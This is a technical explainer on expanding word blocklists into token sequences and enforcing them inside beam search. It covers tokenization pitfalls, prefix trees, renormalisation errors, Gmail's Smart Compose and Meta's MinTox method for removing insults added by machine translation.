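A decoder bans tokens, so each word on a blocklist must first be converted into tokens. For the English version of Smart Compose, Chen and colleagues built the vocabulary from the 50,000 most frequent English words and gave each its own token. Dropping a token therefore removed one word, and the main model had no other way to write it. Each user also had a small extra model whose vocabulary came from their sent mail, so a complete ban would have to cover those words too.

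This guarantee no longer held when Google extended the feature to Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. A vocabulary with the rare words of several languages would have made the model too slow, so Google used word pieces, which combine to spell words that have no token of their own. The change made suggestions somewhat less accurate. In Spanish, 71.73% matched what the user had written, compared with 75.90% for a Spanish model with whole-word tokens. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the ban to word pieces.

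Most language models now build words from pieces, so a team has to convert each blocklist entry into the token sequences that can produce it. This conversion, called expansion, can yield hundreds of sequences for a short entry.

### One entry, many strings

Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. The entry "muppet" therefore has one token sequence at the start of a line and another in the middle of a sentence. An older OpenAI help page lists token 2435 for "time" and token 640 for the same word after a space. Most words in a sentence follow a space, so a team that looks up only the bare word bans only the rarer version. vLLM avoids this by encoding every entry both with and without a leading space.

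Capital letters also change the tokens. OpenAI warns that even if a user bans both versions of "time", the word can still appear with different capitalisation. "Muppet" and "MUPPET" therefore need their own sequences, as do their plurals. With singular and plural forms, three styles of capitals and an optional space, one entry becomes twelve strings.

Punctuation can also change how a word is split into tokens. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Jon, Variš and colleagues trained an English–Czech translator to avoid words supplied with each sentence. In one case, the translator received a forbidden word as two tokens, "útvar" and "ového", but wrote it inside quotation marks as four, "ú", "t", "var" and "ového".

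Token IDs also depend on the tokenizer. In the OpenAI forum post *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* (2023 or later), a user pointed out that "time" had become 1712 without a space and 892 with one in the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A team that keeps its old IDs after switching to a model with a different tokenizer bans arbitrary tokens and lets the listed words through.

### Counting the segmentations

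Each of those strings can be split into tokens in several ways. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or the bytes that store them. To build the tokenizer, the algorithm repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token and records each join in a ranked table. To tokenize new text, it splits the text into characters or bytes and applies the joins in order of rank until no more apply, so the same text always gets the same tokens.

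A tokenizer can split a word in odd places. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the word "tongueless" in Gemma, a Google model. Gemma's vocabulary includes both "tongue" and "less", but its tokenizer splits the word into "tong", "uel" and "ess". Neither "tongue" nor "less" appears as a token because "uel" spans the boundary between them.

The tokenizer's rules determine how input text is split, but the model generates output one token at a time and can produce a listed word through any token sequence that spells it. Of the probability that Gemma gave to all segmentations of "tongueless", about 52% went to "tongue" + "less" and 47% to the tokenizer's own split, so banning only the tokenizer's split would have missed the more likely sequence.

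A word of *n* letters can be split into tokens in at most 2^(*n*−1) ways, because each of the *n* − 1 gaps between letters either contains a cut or doesn't. "Catatonic" has nine letters, so it has at most 2^8 = 256 segmentations. The model can generate only those made entirely of tokens in its vocabulary.

A program can count the ways to segment a word into tokens by working backwards from the end of the word. Suppose a small vocabulary contains the single letters of "silly" and the tokens "il", "ill", "ly" and "silly". There is one way to finish the word from the "y", and there are two from the second "l" ("l" + "y" and "ly"), two from the first "l", five from the "i" and six from the "s". The vocabulary therefore allows six of the 16 ways to divide the word. Geh and colleagues use the same idea in a diagram where each path from start to end is one segmentation.

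Real vocabularies rule out fewer segmentations. Geh and colleagues count 52 for "Tokens" in Meta's Llama 2. Six letters allow at most 32, so the count evidently includes the mark for a preceding space, which raises the limit to 64. If that mark is counted where it occurs, the twelve strings for "muppet" have up to 864 segmentations in total.

Most of these segmentations are very unlikely. For "Tokens", nearly all the probability goes to the tokenizer's own split, and Geh and colleagues found that generated text departed from the tokenizer's split mostly in code and languages other than English. But *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that models still give some probability to token sequences that never occur in their training data, and that even "Hello, world" has hundreds of segmentations.

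These figures also describe models without a ban, and a ban can make the rare segmentations more likely. Suppose that after "cat" a model gives "atonic" a probability of 0.90 and "aton" 0.02, with the remaining 0.08 spread over other tokens. If the system bans "atonic" and renormalises, the probability of "aton" rises to 0.20, and the model may then add "ic" to complete the listed word "catatonic".

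### Banning pieces, first tokens or whole sequences

The crudest method tokenizes each listed word and bans every resulting piece. Lu and Lam (2024), in *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, call their version ToxPrune. They used Llama 3.1's tokenizer to split a list of 254 words into 404 pieces, and stopped the model from generating any of them. The pieces can also be deleted from the model's files, so that someone with a copy of the model can't restore them.

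ToxPrune lowered the average toxicity score of a model trained to swear from 0.89 to 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1 as judged by GPT-4. An ordinary Llama model already scored 0.00, so ToxPrune could not lower it. With ToxPrune, the Llama model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text from 0 to 100, fell from 53.7 to 49.7 on one version of the test conversations and barely changed on the other.

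The share of distinct words in the ordinary model's replies rose from 0.232 to 0.323. Lu and Lam count this as an improvement and suggest it came from removing frequent word pieces that toxic and innocent words share. If they are right, the ban also changed text that contained nothing offensive.

Lu and Lam offer an allowlist to protect important words. Their method removes a word from the blocklist if it shares a token with a word on the allowlist. If "catatonic" and "catalogue" both begin with the token "cat", a team can protect "catalogue" only by permitting "catatonic".

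Banning the individual tokens of a listed word also leaves gaps, because the ban covers only the tokens the tokenizer produces for that word. If "cat" and "atonic" are banned, a model whose vocabulary includes "c", "at", "aton" and "ic" can still generate "catatonic" from those tokens.

People can ban individual pieces of a word by accident. Vellum's *What is Logit Bias and how to use it* gives two tokens for "stupid" at the start of a text and one after a space. Its sample code bans all three tokens separately, which also affects every other word that uses either of the first two.

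Banning only the first token of each sequence removes fewer tokens but still blocks words that aren't on the list. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" blocks every word that the tokenizer starts with that token, including "cat" itself. The model can still write a common word such as "category" if it has its own token. Paech and colleagues also found that long lists of first-token bans badly damaged the text.

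The most precise expansion bans only the whole sequence. To block "catatonic", the system allows "cat" and blocks "atonic" only when it comes next, so "catalogue" can still be generated. The system must therefore track how much of each entry each hypothesis has matched. OpenAI's logit_bias parameter can't do this, so a customer who has only that parameter should use it for single-token entries and string matching for the rest.

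A whole-sequence ban can keep some tokens usable that a piece ban would remove. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) took a list of bad words, added a version of each with a leading space, and tokenized the result with Llama 3's tokenizer. This gave 871 different tokens, which they call "possibly-bad" because some are harmful only next to certain others. A piece ban would have removed all 871. Their method instead rejects sentences that contain a complete listed word.

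Matching whole token sequences brings back the problem of alternative segmentations, because the filter misses a word if its tokens form a sequence that isn't on the list. Ahmed and colleagues avoid listing every sequence by converting each candidate sentence to the tokenizer's own split before checking it, so "tongue" + "less" and "tong" + "uel" + "ess" become the same sequence. A system can get a similar result by converting each hypothesis back into text and searching it for the listed words, as string matching does on finished output.

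With either method, a token sequence may be complete before the word is. If "goose" consists of "go" and "ose", blocking "ose" after "go" also prevents "gooseberry". To tell the two words apart, the system has to wait for the next token and check whether it begins a new word.

### Related word forms

Jon and colleagues compared piece bans with whole-sequence bans in English-to-Czech translation. In one experiment, they translated 50 sentences, forbade the words that didn't appear in any of the human reference translations, and translated the sentences again. At the strictest setting, beam search dropped every hypothesis that contained a forbidden piece under the piece ban, or a complete forbidden sequence under the whole-sequence ban. BLEU was 47.4 with the piece ban and 49.4 with the whole-sequence ban.

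The whole-sequence ban left 5% of the forbidden words in the translations, and the piece ban left 3%. Both figures should be zero if the bans covered every way of writing the words. The remaining words were presumably split into different tokens or capitalised differently, since the count ignored capitalisation.

Changes in word endings were a much larger problem. Jon and colleagues measured them on the translator they had trained to avoid supplied words. Only 9% of the forbidden words appeared in the output in exactly the same form, but the figure was 34% when they reduced every word to its dictionary form before counting. In one sentence with eight forbidden words, four appeared with different endings and a fifth with a different spelling.

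Jon and colleagues tried to close this gap by training the translator on stems, which are words with their endings removed. The difference between the two counts shrank from 25 percentage points to 17, which they describe as a partial success. But the change made the method work less well for a blocklist. The share of forbidden words that appeared in the output in the same form rose from 9% to 22%, the share in any form rose from 34% to 39%, and BLEU fell from 38.5 to 36.9.

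Stem-based bans have since worked better when applied during decoding. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using certain related words. When Gemma 3 was only instructed to avoid the forbidden words and their relatives, it used one in about 7% of its descriptions. Two stem-based bans each reduced this to zero. However, the same software enforced the bans and counted the violations, so it would have neither blocked nor counted a form it failed to recognise.

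The two bans differed greatly in how much else they blocked. One was fixed before the model started writing and covered every token that began with a forbidden stem or could itself begin one. On average, it removed 469 of Gemma's 262,145 tokens per card. It removed 2,171 for a card that forbade "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation of surprise, because many tokens begin with "per" ("for") or "la" ("the"), including those for "permitting" and "larghezza" ("width").

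The other ban let the model finish each word, compared its stem with the forbidden stems, and backtracked if they matched. It removed nothing in advance, so "per" and "la" remained available. This is probably the better way for a product team to handle inflection if backtracking is practical. If it isn't, the team can list the inflected forms as separate strings and expand each one.

### Languages written without spaces

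Spaces between words make it easier to expand a listed word into token sequences. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that byte-pair tokens don't cross these spaces, so a tokenizer always splits a word the same way if it has a space on either side. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a single token can contain the end of one word and the start of the next. If a listed word begins or ends in the middle of a token, the sequence made by tokenizing that word on its own won't match it.

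Searching the text instead of the tokens solves this, but a listed word can then match across the boundary between two harmless words. The Japanese name for the Tokyo Metropolis, 東京都, contains 京都, the name of Kyoto. If a company blocks "Kyoto" after a disaster there, a plain text search will also block every mention of the Tokyo Metropolis. To avoid this, the system needs software that finds word boundaries, or a list of longer phrases to exempt.

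A tokenizer that works with bytes may also split a rare character into two or three tokens. A common Chinese character takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, so an entry with two such characters has six bytes and up to 32 segmentations. Banning individual pieces is especially harmful here, since a single-byte token can be part of hundreds of unrelated characters.

Chinese has no capital letters and almost no inflection, so a blocklist doesn't need extra strings for either. But Chinese is written without spaces, and the studies of Czech and Italian, which use them, can't show how well a ban works in that case. Unusual segmentations may also matter more in some languages than in others. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that how well models handle them varies by language, so a team should test each language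 it supports.

### Checklist for testing an expansion

- **Tokenizer:** Build the expansion with the tokenizer of the model in use, and rebuild it whenever the model changes. Convert every banned sequence back into text and compare it with the entry.
- **Position:** Test each entry at the start of a line, after a space, and after an opening quotation mark, a bracket and a hyphen.
- **Capitals and endings:** Test every inflected form in lower case, with an initial capital and in all capitals.
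- **Segmentations:** Feed the checker alternative segmentations of each entry and confirm that it stops them all. For long words, take a random sample. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* gives every segmentation an equal chance by weighting each branch of the diagram by the number of segmentations beyond it.
- **Tokens banned everywhere:** Print the tokens that the system bans regardless of context, and have someone read them. Short pieces and common words such as "per" usually indicate a mistake.
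- **Innocent neighbours:** Check that the system can still write words that share pieces with an entry, such as "catalogue" and "gooseberry".
- **Real output:** Generate text from ordinary prompts with the ban on, then search the finished text for each entry and its dictionary form. If a listed word appears, add the token sequence that produced it to the tests.

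## Applying the ban inside beam search

Once a team has turned its blocklist into token sequences, beam search needs only a small addition to enforce it. *ParaBank* (2019), a collection of paraphrases made by requiring or forbidding certain words in a translator's output, describes the intended effect as generating the best text possible under those constraints. Beam search doesn't always find that text. How close it comes depends on when the system applies the ban and what it does with the probability the model had assigned to a banned token.

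### The algorithm

At each step of the search:

1. The model scores every token in the vocabulary as a continuation of each hypothesis, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. For each hypothesis, the system finds the entries whose earlier tokens the hypothesis has just produced. An entry of one token has no earlier tokens, so it always counts.
3. The system sets the score of any token that would complete one of these entries to minus infinity.
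4. It adds the logarithm of each token's probability to the hypothesis's running total, and ranks the extensions of all hypotheses together.
5. It keeps the best extensions, up to the beam width, and discards the rest.

If "silly goose" is on the blocklist, "goose" is banned after "Don't be a silly" but allowed after "Look at the", even when both hypotheses are in the same beam. A hypothesis that completes a blocklist entry has a total score of minus infinity, which no later token can raise.

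The ban requires no extra runs of the model. Forcing a word into the text is much harder, because the search has to reserve places for hypotheses that haven't reached the word yet. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026) compares two established methods for forcing *k* words, which need model runs per token in proportion to *k* and 2^*k* respectively. Jon and colleagues point out that when all the constraints are bans, one widely used algorithm of this kind only filters out the hypotheses that would introduce a forbidden word.

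### The prefix tree

Step 2 can be slow if the list is long. vLLM stores the bans on single tokens in one array, which it adds to the logits at every step. It checks longer entries one by one, comparing each entry's opening tokens with the latest tokens in the text and banning the entry's last token if they match.

This is fine for a few dozen phrases, but a blocklist that covers alternative segmentations can be very large. If each of 1,000 entries expands into 864 sequences, as "muppet" can, a search with a beam width of 4 makes almost 3.5 million comparisons for every token it adds. In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2024), Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues banned only the insult they had found in a first translation, partly because banning their whole word list took more computation.

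A prefix tree, or trie, avoids most of these comparisons by storing sequences that start with the same tokens on a shared branch. Uber Eats uses one to hold everything its model may write. Jon and colleagues use one for banned sequences, similar to the tree in *Improved Lexically Constrained Decoding for Translation and Monolingual Rewriting* (Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2019). Each node represents a token from an entry and lists the next tokens that would complete an entry. When a hypothesis produces the node's token, the system penalises the listed tokens at the following step.

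Suppose every word is one token and the blocklist contains "you muppet", "you silly thing" and "silly goose". The tree has two branches at the root, "you" and "silly". The "you" node lists "muppet" and leads to its own "silly" node, which lists "thing". The "silly" node at the root lists "goose". A hypothesis that ends in "you silly" has reached both "silly" nodes, so the system must ban both "thing" and "goose".

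Code that follows only one branch at a time can miss a banned phrase that begins inside another. If the list contains "you silly thing" and "silly goose", the code stays on the branch for "you silly thing" and lets the model write "you silly goose". The entry for "silly goose" therefore works in most sentences but fails after particular words. To prevent this, the system has to start a new match at every token and continue the old ones.

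The number of partial matches to track stays small. If the longest banned sequence has eight tokens, a hypothesis can be partway through at most seven matches, one for each possible starting point. Four hypotheses then need at most 28 lookups per step, however many entries the blocklist contains.

### Hugging Face's processor

Teams that use Hugging Face's library don't have to write code for the ban themselves. The library's NoBadWordsLogitsProcessor takes a list of token sequences, called bad_words_ids, and stops the model from generating any of them. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, for version 5.9 of the library, demonstrates it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Given the opening "In a word, the cake is a", GPT-2 continued with "bit of a mess". With "mess" on the list, it generated "bit of a surprise".

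According to the documentation, users should tokenize the words with the add_prefix_space setting, which puts a space before each word. Only some of the library's slower tokenizers support this setting, because the faster ones handle leading spaces in a separate component. A team that copies the example should therefore check that the space is there.

According to the documentation, the processor can receive logits outside beam search, but in beam search it receives log probabilities, which have already been through the softmax. If the system sets a logit to minus infinity and then applies the softmax, the softmax renormalises the remaining probabilities. If it sets a log probability to minus infinity, the other tokens keep their scores, unless the team adds a renormalising step to its beam search. This difference affects which text beam search selects. Lu and Lam likewise draw from a rescaled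 distribution when sampling, but for beam search they suggest setting the token's probability to zero so that the candidate drops out.

### A worked example

This example, with invented probabilities, shows how much renormalisation can change. A beam search of width 2 is continuing "They are". The most likely next tokens are "id" (0.40) and "kind" (0.25), so the search keeps both. After "id", the model gives "iots" 0.90, "entical" 0.07 and "le" 0.03. After "kind", it gives "people" 0.60 and "souls" 0.30. The blocklist contains "idiots", so the system bans "iots" after "id".

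| Continuation | No ban | Ban, no renormalisation | Ban, then renormalisation | True probability given no "idiots" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiots" | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "kind people" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.234 |
| "kind souls" | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| "identical" | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.044 |
| "idle" | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.019 |

Without a ban, "idiots" wins easily. With the ban and no renormalisation, "kind people" wins at 0.15, and "identical" is far behind.

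Renormalisation reverses this order. Banning "iots" leaves only 0.10 of the probability after "id", so "entical" rises from 0.07 to 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.70. The probability of "identical" then becomes 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. "Kind people" stays at 0.15 because the system banned nothing after "kind".

A search with a beam width of 1 discards "kind" in the first step, before the ban has any effect. It keeps only "id", so it writes "They are identical" whether or not it renormalises.

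Even at width 2, "id" takes up a place in the beam that would be better given to another token. Suppose the third most likely first token is "here", at 0.20, and "again" follows it with a probability of 0.95. "They are here again" then has a probability of 0.19 and should rank above "They are kind people". But the search has already dropped "here" and kept "id", although the blocklist rules out 90% of what follows "id". A width of 3 would have kept "here" as well.

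### Local and true probabilities

Papay and Klinger describe constrained decoding as conditioning the model on its text being permitted. In the example, this means excluding every text that contains "idiots", which removes 0.36 of the probability and leaves 0.64. The true probability of "identical" is therefore 0.028 / 0.64, or about 0.044. Renormalising after the ban gives 0.28, which is 6.4 times too high.

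In general, let P(x) be the model's probability for a complete text x, and let A be the event that the text contains no entry. For any permitted text,

P(x | A) = P(x) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every text, so dividing by it doesn't change their order. A search that leaves the remaining probabilities unchanged therefore ranks finished texts correctly, as long as it hasn't already pruned the best one. Averaging over length complicates this slightly, because dividing by P(A) then raises a short text's score more than a long one's.

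Renormalising at each step divides by a different number. Let Z_t be the share of the probability that remains after the ban at step t. Then

P_local(x) = P(x) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

For "kind people", every Z is 1. For "identical", Z_2 is 0.10, so its probability increases tenfold. A text's probability therefore increases most when the text avoids a banned word to which the model had given a high probability.

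The error starts one step before the ban. For a hypothesis h and a next token v, the correct probability is

P(v | h, A) = p(v | h) × P(A | h, v) / P(A | h)

Here P(A | h, v) is the chance that the text will avoid the blocklist if v comes next. For "id" this chance is only 0.10, so the correct probability of "id" in the first step is 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.64 = 0.0625. For "kind" the chance is 1, which gives 0.25 / 0.64, or about 0.39. Renormalisation leaves "id" at 0.40 because the system bans nothing until the next step. Multiplying 0.0625 by 0.70 gives the correct probability of "identical", 0.044.

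This correction would require knowing what share of each token's possible continuations the blocklist rules out. Papay and Klinger note that beam search in general compares hypotheses by the tokens they already contain, without considering the likelihood of later tokens. Methods that correct the distortion have to estimate that likelihood or compensate afterwards.

The problem is worse with sampling, because a sampler must draw one of the remaining tokens. With these numbers, it would write "They are identical" 28% of the time instead of 4.4%.

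Renormalisation is justified when it reflects something the system has learned. If a Gmail user has typed "T", Smart Compose limits its first step to words that begin with that letter. The candidates all extend the same text, so renormalising would divide their probabilities by the same share and leave their order unchanged. Their higher scores would be justified because the user has started a word with "T", whereas a blocklist provides no information about what the user wants to write.

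### When the tool can stay silent

Smart Compose hides its best suggestion if the average log probability per token is too low. Suppose the threshold is −0.7, which for two tokens means a probability of about 0.25. Without a ban, "idiots" would score −0.51 and the user would see it. With the ban and no renormalisation, the best suggestion is "kind people" at −0.95, so the user sees nothing. With renormalisation, the best suggestion is "identical" at −0.64, so the user sees it, although the model gave it a probability of only 0.028.

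Showing nothing is better because the threshold is meant to hold back suggestions the user probably doesn't want, and a user who was about to write "idiots" doesn't want "identical". Even with its true conditional probability, "kind people" scores −0.73, just below the threshold.

Chen and colleagues say that Smart Compose's search takes its probabilities from the softmax and then picks the most likely tokens, but they don't say whether it renormalises after dropping a token. If the system drops tokens when it picks, the others keep their original scores and the threshold works as intended.

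A translation system has to return a translation, so without renormalisation it would return "They are kind people", reversing the meaning of a source sentence that called them idiots. In a real example from Costa-jussà and colleagues, the source was harmless, but their system translated "a hearing-impaired girl" into Catalan with an insult. After the ban, it wrote "una noia de l'herring", which is nonsense. A translation system can still respond to a low score by showing a warning or the original sentence beside the translation, but only if renormalisation hasn't raised the score.

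### Penalties and partial bans

The same prefix tree can apply a soft penalty. Subtracting a number *c* from the log probability of "iots" divides the probability of "idiots" by *e* to the power of *c*. In the worked example, "idiots" ranks below "kind people" once *c* is greater than ln(0.36 / 0.15), or about 0.88. The same penalty might not be enough after another opening where the best alternative is less probable.

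Jon and colleagues tested penalties by making their English–Czech translator rephrase its own translations. They penalised every word of the first version except very common ones, applying the penalty when a token would complete a listed word. With a penalty of 1, 62% of the listed words still appeared in the second version, and BLEU fell from 46.5 without a penalty to 42.6. With a penalty of 3, 30% still appeared, and BLEU fell to 26.8. This is a far harsher test than a blocklist, which affects few words in most sentences, but it shows that even a penalty large enough to ruin the translation doesn't guarantee that a word will disappear.

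The whole-sequence ban also has a milder setting, which removes a hypothesis only if the log probability of the forbidden token is below a set limit. This could suit a translator, since a word with a high probability may well be the correct one, but it doesn't suit a blocklist of insults, because with a limit of −0.2 (a probability of 0.82), "iots" would survive at 0.90.

### Faults and their signs

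The worked example makes a good automated test. A team can replace the model with a table of the example's probabilities. They can then check that the search returns "kind people" at width 2 and "identical" at width 1, and that it shows nothing at either width with the threshold on. Checking only that "idiots" never appears would miss several of the faults below.

A common mistake is to apply the ban after the search has selected the most likely tokens. Smart Compose extends each hypothesis by its *k* most likely tokens, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether unwanted tokens are removed before or after this selection. Suppose *k* is 2 and the most likely tokens after "id" are "iots" and "iotic", both of which complete listed words. If the ban comes after the selection, the hypothesis has no extensions left, even though "entical" was the third most likely token. A sign of this mistake is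 that hypotheses have fewer than *k* extensions whenever a listed word was likely.

Applying the ban after pruning wastes places in the beam. In the worked example, the two best texts before the ban are "idiots" and "kind people". Removing "idiots" after pruning leaves one hypothesis instead of two, because the search has already discarded "kind souls". If the number of surviving hypotheses is logged, the count will fall each time the ban removes one.

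The order also matters when a system combines two models. At each step of the search, Smart Compose mixes the predictions of its main model with those of the user's personal model:

P_final = α × P_personal + (1 − α) × P_global

If the system bans a word only in the main model, the personal model can still suggest it. Google's tests gave the most accurate suggestions when α, the weight of the personal model, was 0.4. At that weight, a banned word with a probability of 0.10 in the personal model still has a probability of 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 in the mixture of the two models. Applying the ban to the mixture prevents this fault, which shows up as a listed word that appears for some users and never for others.

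Matches can also be attached to the wrong hypothesis. In the worked example, the first place in the beam holds "id" and the second holds "kind". After the ban, both survivors, "kind people" and "kind souls", descend from "kind". If the code stores its position in the tree by place in the beam, the first survivor gets the match that began with "id". The system may then ban harmless tokens and miss real entries. This error occurs only at beam widths above 1. To prevent it, the code must copy each match along with its hypothesis or recompute it from the text at every step.

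To help trace such faults, beam search in Hugging Face's library can return the model's unprocessed logits, the scores after processing and a record of which hypothesis each token came from. Comparing the logits with the processed scores shows where the ban took effect, and the record shows whether it was applied to the right text.

A beam can also run empty. A blocklist alone rarely causes this, because it leaves thousands of other tokens, but it can when combined with another restriction. For example, if a Smart Compose user has typed "idio", the first step may consider only words that begin with those letters, and the blocklist may contain all of them. The system should then suggest nothing. Faulty code still ranks the candidates, which are all tied at minus infinity, and may pick a banned word. If the code renormalises, it divides zero by zero and gets an invalid number that spreads to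 later scores. The system should remove every candidate with a score of minus infinity before ranking, and stop if none are left. A translator needs a fallback for this case, such as a second search with a wider beam.

Near-identical hypotheses are harder to fix because the code may be working correctly. If the beam holds "They are a bunch of id" and "They are a pack of id", the log will show the ban acting on both at once, then a sharp drop in the best score. A wider beam helps only if the extra hypotheses start differently. Otherwise the system needs diverse beam search or backtracking.

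The last fault is missing a banned phrase that begins in the user's text and ends in the completion. If a user has typed "You silly", a system that checks only the tokens it has generated can suggest "goose" and complete the banned phrase. Hugging Face's documentation says that its processor for preventing repeated phrases checks the prompt as well as the output when the model is decoder-only. The entry for NoBadWordsLogitsProcessor doesn't mention the prompt, so a team should test whether that processor does the same. Smart Compose reuses cached results from earlier keystrokes, and a system that does this while tracking banned phrases with a prefix tree also has to restore its position in the tree.

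The boundary can also fall inside a word, as when the user has typed "idi". The ban still applies in Smart Compose's English model because that model reads only the complete words and has a single token for "idiots". A model that builds words from pieces may instead read "idi" as the end of the prompt and add "ots", and the banned sequences may not include that split. Searching the combined text catches both cases. To test for them, a team can cut each entry at every point, give the model the first part as the user's text, and check that beam search never supplies the rest.

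## A worked case: removing added insults from machine translation

Machine translation sometimes adds an insult to a sentence that had none, an error researchers call added toxicity. In 2023, Meta's speech and text translation model SeamlessM4T translated "stocky" in "I'm a stocky girl" into Spanish as "estúpida" (stupid). Costa-jussà and colleagues built MinTox, published in 2024, to remove added toxicity with a hard ban inside beam search. They also measured the ban's effects, which Google did not do for Smart Compose.

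### Where the insults come from

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* measured how often NLLB, Meta's 2022 text translation model, added insults. The test sentences came from HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences that combine templates such as "I am a ..." with nearly 600 descriptions of people. None of the English sentences contained a listed insult. Across 164 target languages, the share of translations that contained one ranged from 0% to 5%, and it was below 1% in all but 13 languages.

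Some of these insults are mistranslations, like the one for "stocky". Others are hallucinations, which correspond to nothing in the source. *Seamless* (2023), on the second version of SeamlessM4T, gives an example in which "a dark-skinned sister" became "escura e estúpida" (dark and stupid) in Portuguese. To separate the two causes, the HolisticBias study estimated how much each output word depended on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. About 46% of the insults that replaced a description depended strongly on the source, which suggests mistranslation. Many of the rest were probably hallucinations. The highest rate of added insults, 3.0%, came from nonsense words such as "blicket", which have no correct translation.

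Cleaning the training data helps, but it requires training the model again. In one experiment from the same study, discarding every training pair with more listed words on one side than the other reduced the number of hits from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish and from 1,910 to 360 in Catalan, with almost no change in translation quality.

### How MinTox works

MinTox handles each sentence in four steps:

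1. It translates the sentence with an ordinary beam search of width 5 and no ban.
2. A detector called ETOX compares the translation with Toxicity-200, Meta's word lists for 200 languages. If nothing matches, the user gets this translation.
3. If something matches, ETOX checks the source sentence against the list for its own language. A match there suggests that the insult belongs in the translation, so MinTox leaves it alone.
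4. If the source has no match, MinTox tokenizes the words it found in the translation, adds versions with different capitals, and runs the beam search again with those token sequences banned.

For "I'm a stocky girl", the second search replaced "estúpida" with "robusta", the word in the human reference translation.

According to *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*, ETOX counts an entry only if it has a space or the end of the line on each side, so an entry for "goose" would not match "gooseberry". For languages written without spaces, ETOX compares tokens instead, which makes accidental matches more likely.

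Toxicity-200's creators warned about using the lists to suppress output, and checking the source partly addresses that concern. But MinTox checks whole sentences, so if the source contains one insult and the translation contains two, it keeps both. It can also flag a faithful translation as an added insult when the two lists don't correspond, for example if the English list lacks "muppet" but the Spanish list has its equivalent.

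The extra computation is small because only sentences with a hit need a second search. If 0.6% of sentences have a hit, translation takes roughly 0.6% more computation, plus the word matching. But users wait about twice as long for those sentences.

Deleting the insult would be quicker, but it can leave a sentence incomplete. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023) tried this in *ReSeTOX* and got sentences such as "Hola soy un abuelo sin" ("Hello I'm a grandfather without"). For Spanish, perplexity, a language-model score that tends to be higher for less natural text, rose from 147 to 660.

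### The result, and a rival method

ReSeTOX, their own method, changes the model's calculations instead of banning words. At each step of the beam search, a detector examines the partial translation. If it finds an insult, the system adjusts the stored values that determine how earlier words influence the next one, then repeats the step. The adjustment tries to reduce

L = α × L_m + (1 − α) × L_f

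L_m is low when the model gives high probability to tokens that the detector scores as harmless. L_f is low when the new probabilities stay close to the original ones. The method never sets a word's probability to zero, and because García Gilabert and colleagues gave L_f a weight of 0.8, it favours staying close to the original translation.

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared the two methods on the smaller NLLB model, translating from English into 144 languages. They used HolisticBias and FLORES, a benchmark of formal sentences with human reference translations.

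| System | Added toxicity, FLORES | BLEU, FLORES | Added toxicity, HolisticBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.592% | 17.96 | 0.407% |
| ReSeTOX | 0.585% | 16.59 | 0.232% |
| MinTox | 0.033% | 17.29 | 0.030% |

MinTox removed 94% of the added toxicity that ETOX detected on FLORES, and ReSeTOX about 1%. On HolisticBias, the figures were 93% and 43%.

The ban alone probably doesn't explain the fall in BLEU. MinTox retranslates only about 0.6% of the FLORES sentences, so even if none of the new translations shared a word with its reference, BLEU should fall by roughly 0.1, not 0.67. ReSeTOX also did worse here than in its creators' own test on the same benchmark, keeping 92% of the original BLEU score rather than 99.5%. Something else may have differed between the runs. When Costa-jussà and colleagues used MinTox to translate speech into text, BLEU fell by no more than 0.03.

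### Text and speech

With SeamlessM4T, MinTox removed 83% to 94% of the added toxicity from text output, but only 24% to 54% from speech. To produce speech, the model first translates into text, then converts the text into units of sound and turns these into audio. The ban applies only to the text, so an insult can still arise in the two later stages.

Some of the gap comes from the measurement. ETOX can't match words in audio, so the team first transcribed the speech with OpenAI's Whisper. In one case, Whisper joined the Catalan word for "mum" to the letter after it, which produced a vulgar word. In another, the written translation of "I'm a NIMBY child" contained "imbecil" without its accent, and ETOX missed it. The transcript of the spoken translation had the correct spelling, "imbècil", so ETOX counted an insult only there, even though both translations contained the same one.

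### Banning one word or the whole list

In a preliminary test on speech translated into text, Costa-jussà and colleagues also tried banning the entire list in the second search instead of only the detected words. This lowered the remaining added toxicity from 0.176% to 0.080% for translation out of English and from 0.314% to zero for translation into English. BLEU also fell, from 24.92 to 23.89 out of English and from 22.58 to 22.09 into English. On HolisticBias, the remaining toxicity fell from 0.031% to 0.014%, with no change in estimated quality.

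The team considered these gains too small to justify the extra computation. They are small in absolute terms, but the longer ban removed more than half of what the shorter one had left. The longer ban prevents the second search from replacing one listed insult with another. Checking the second translation too, and running a third search if it contains a new insult, would do the same with less computation. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure this way but didn't test it.

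### The word that came back

The team included native speakers of Spanish and Catalan, so they checked by hand the SeamlessM4T sentences in which ETOX had found an insult. In Catalan, MinTox reduced the number of real insults that ETOX detected from 231 to 21. Eighteen of the remaining 21 were the same word, "porqueria" (roughly "crap").

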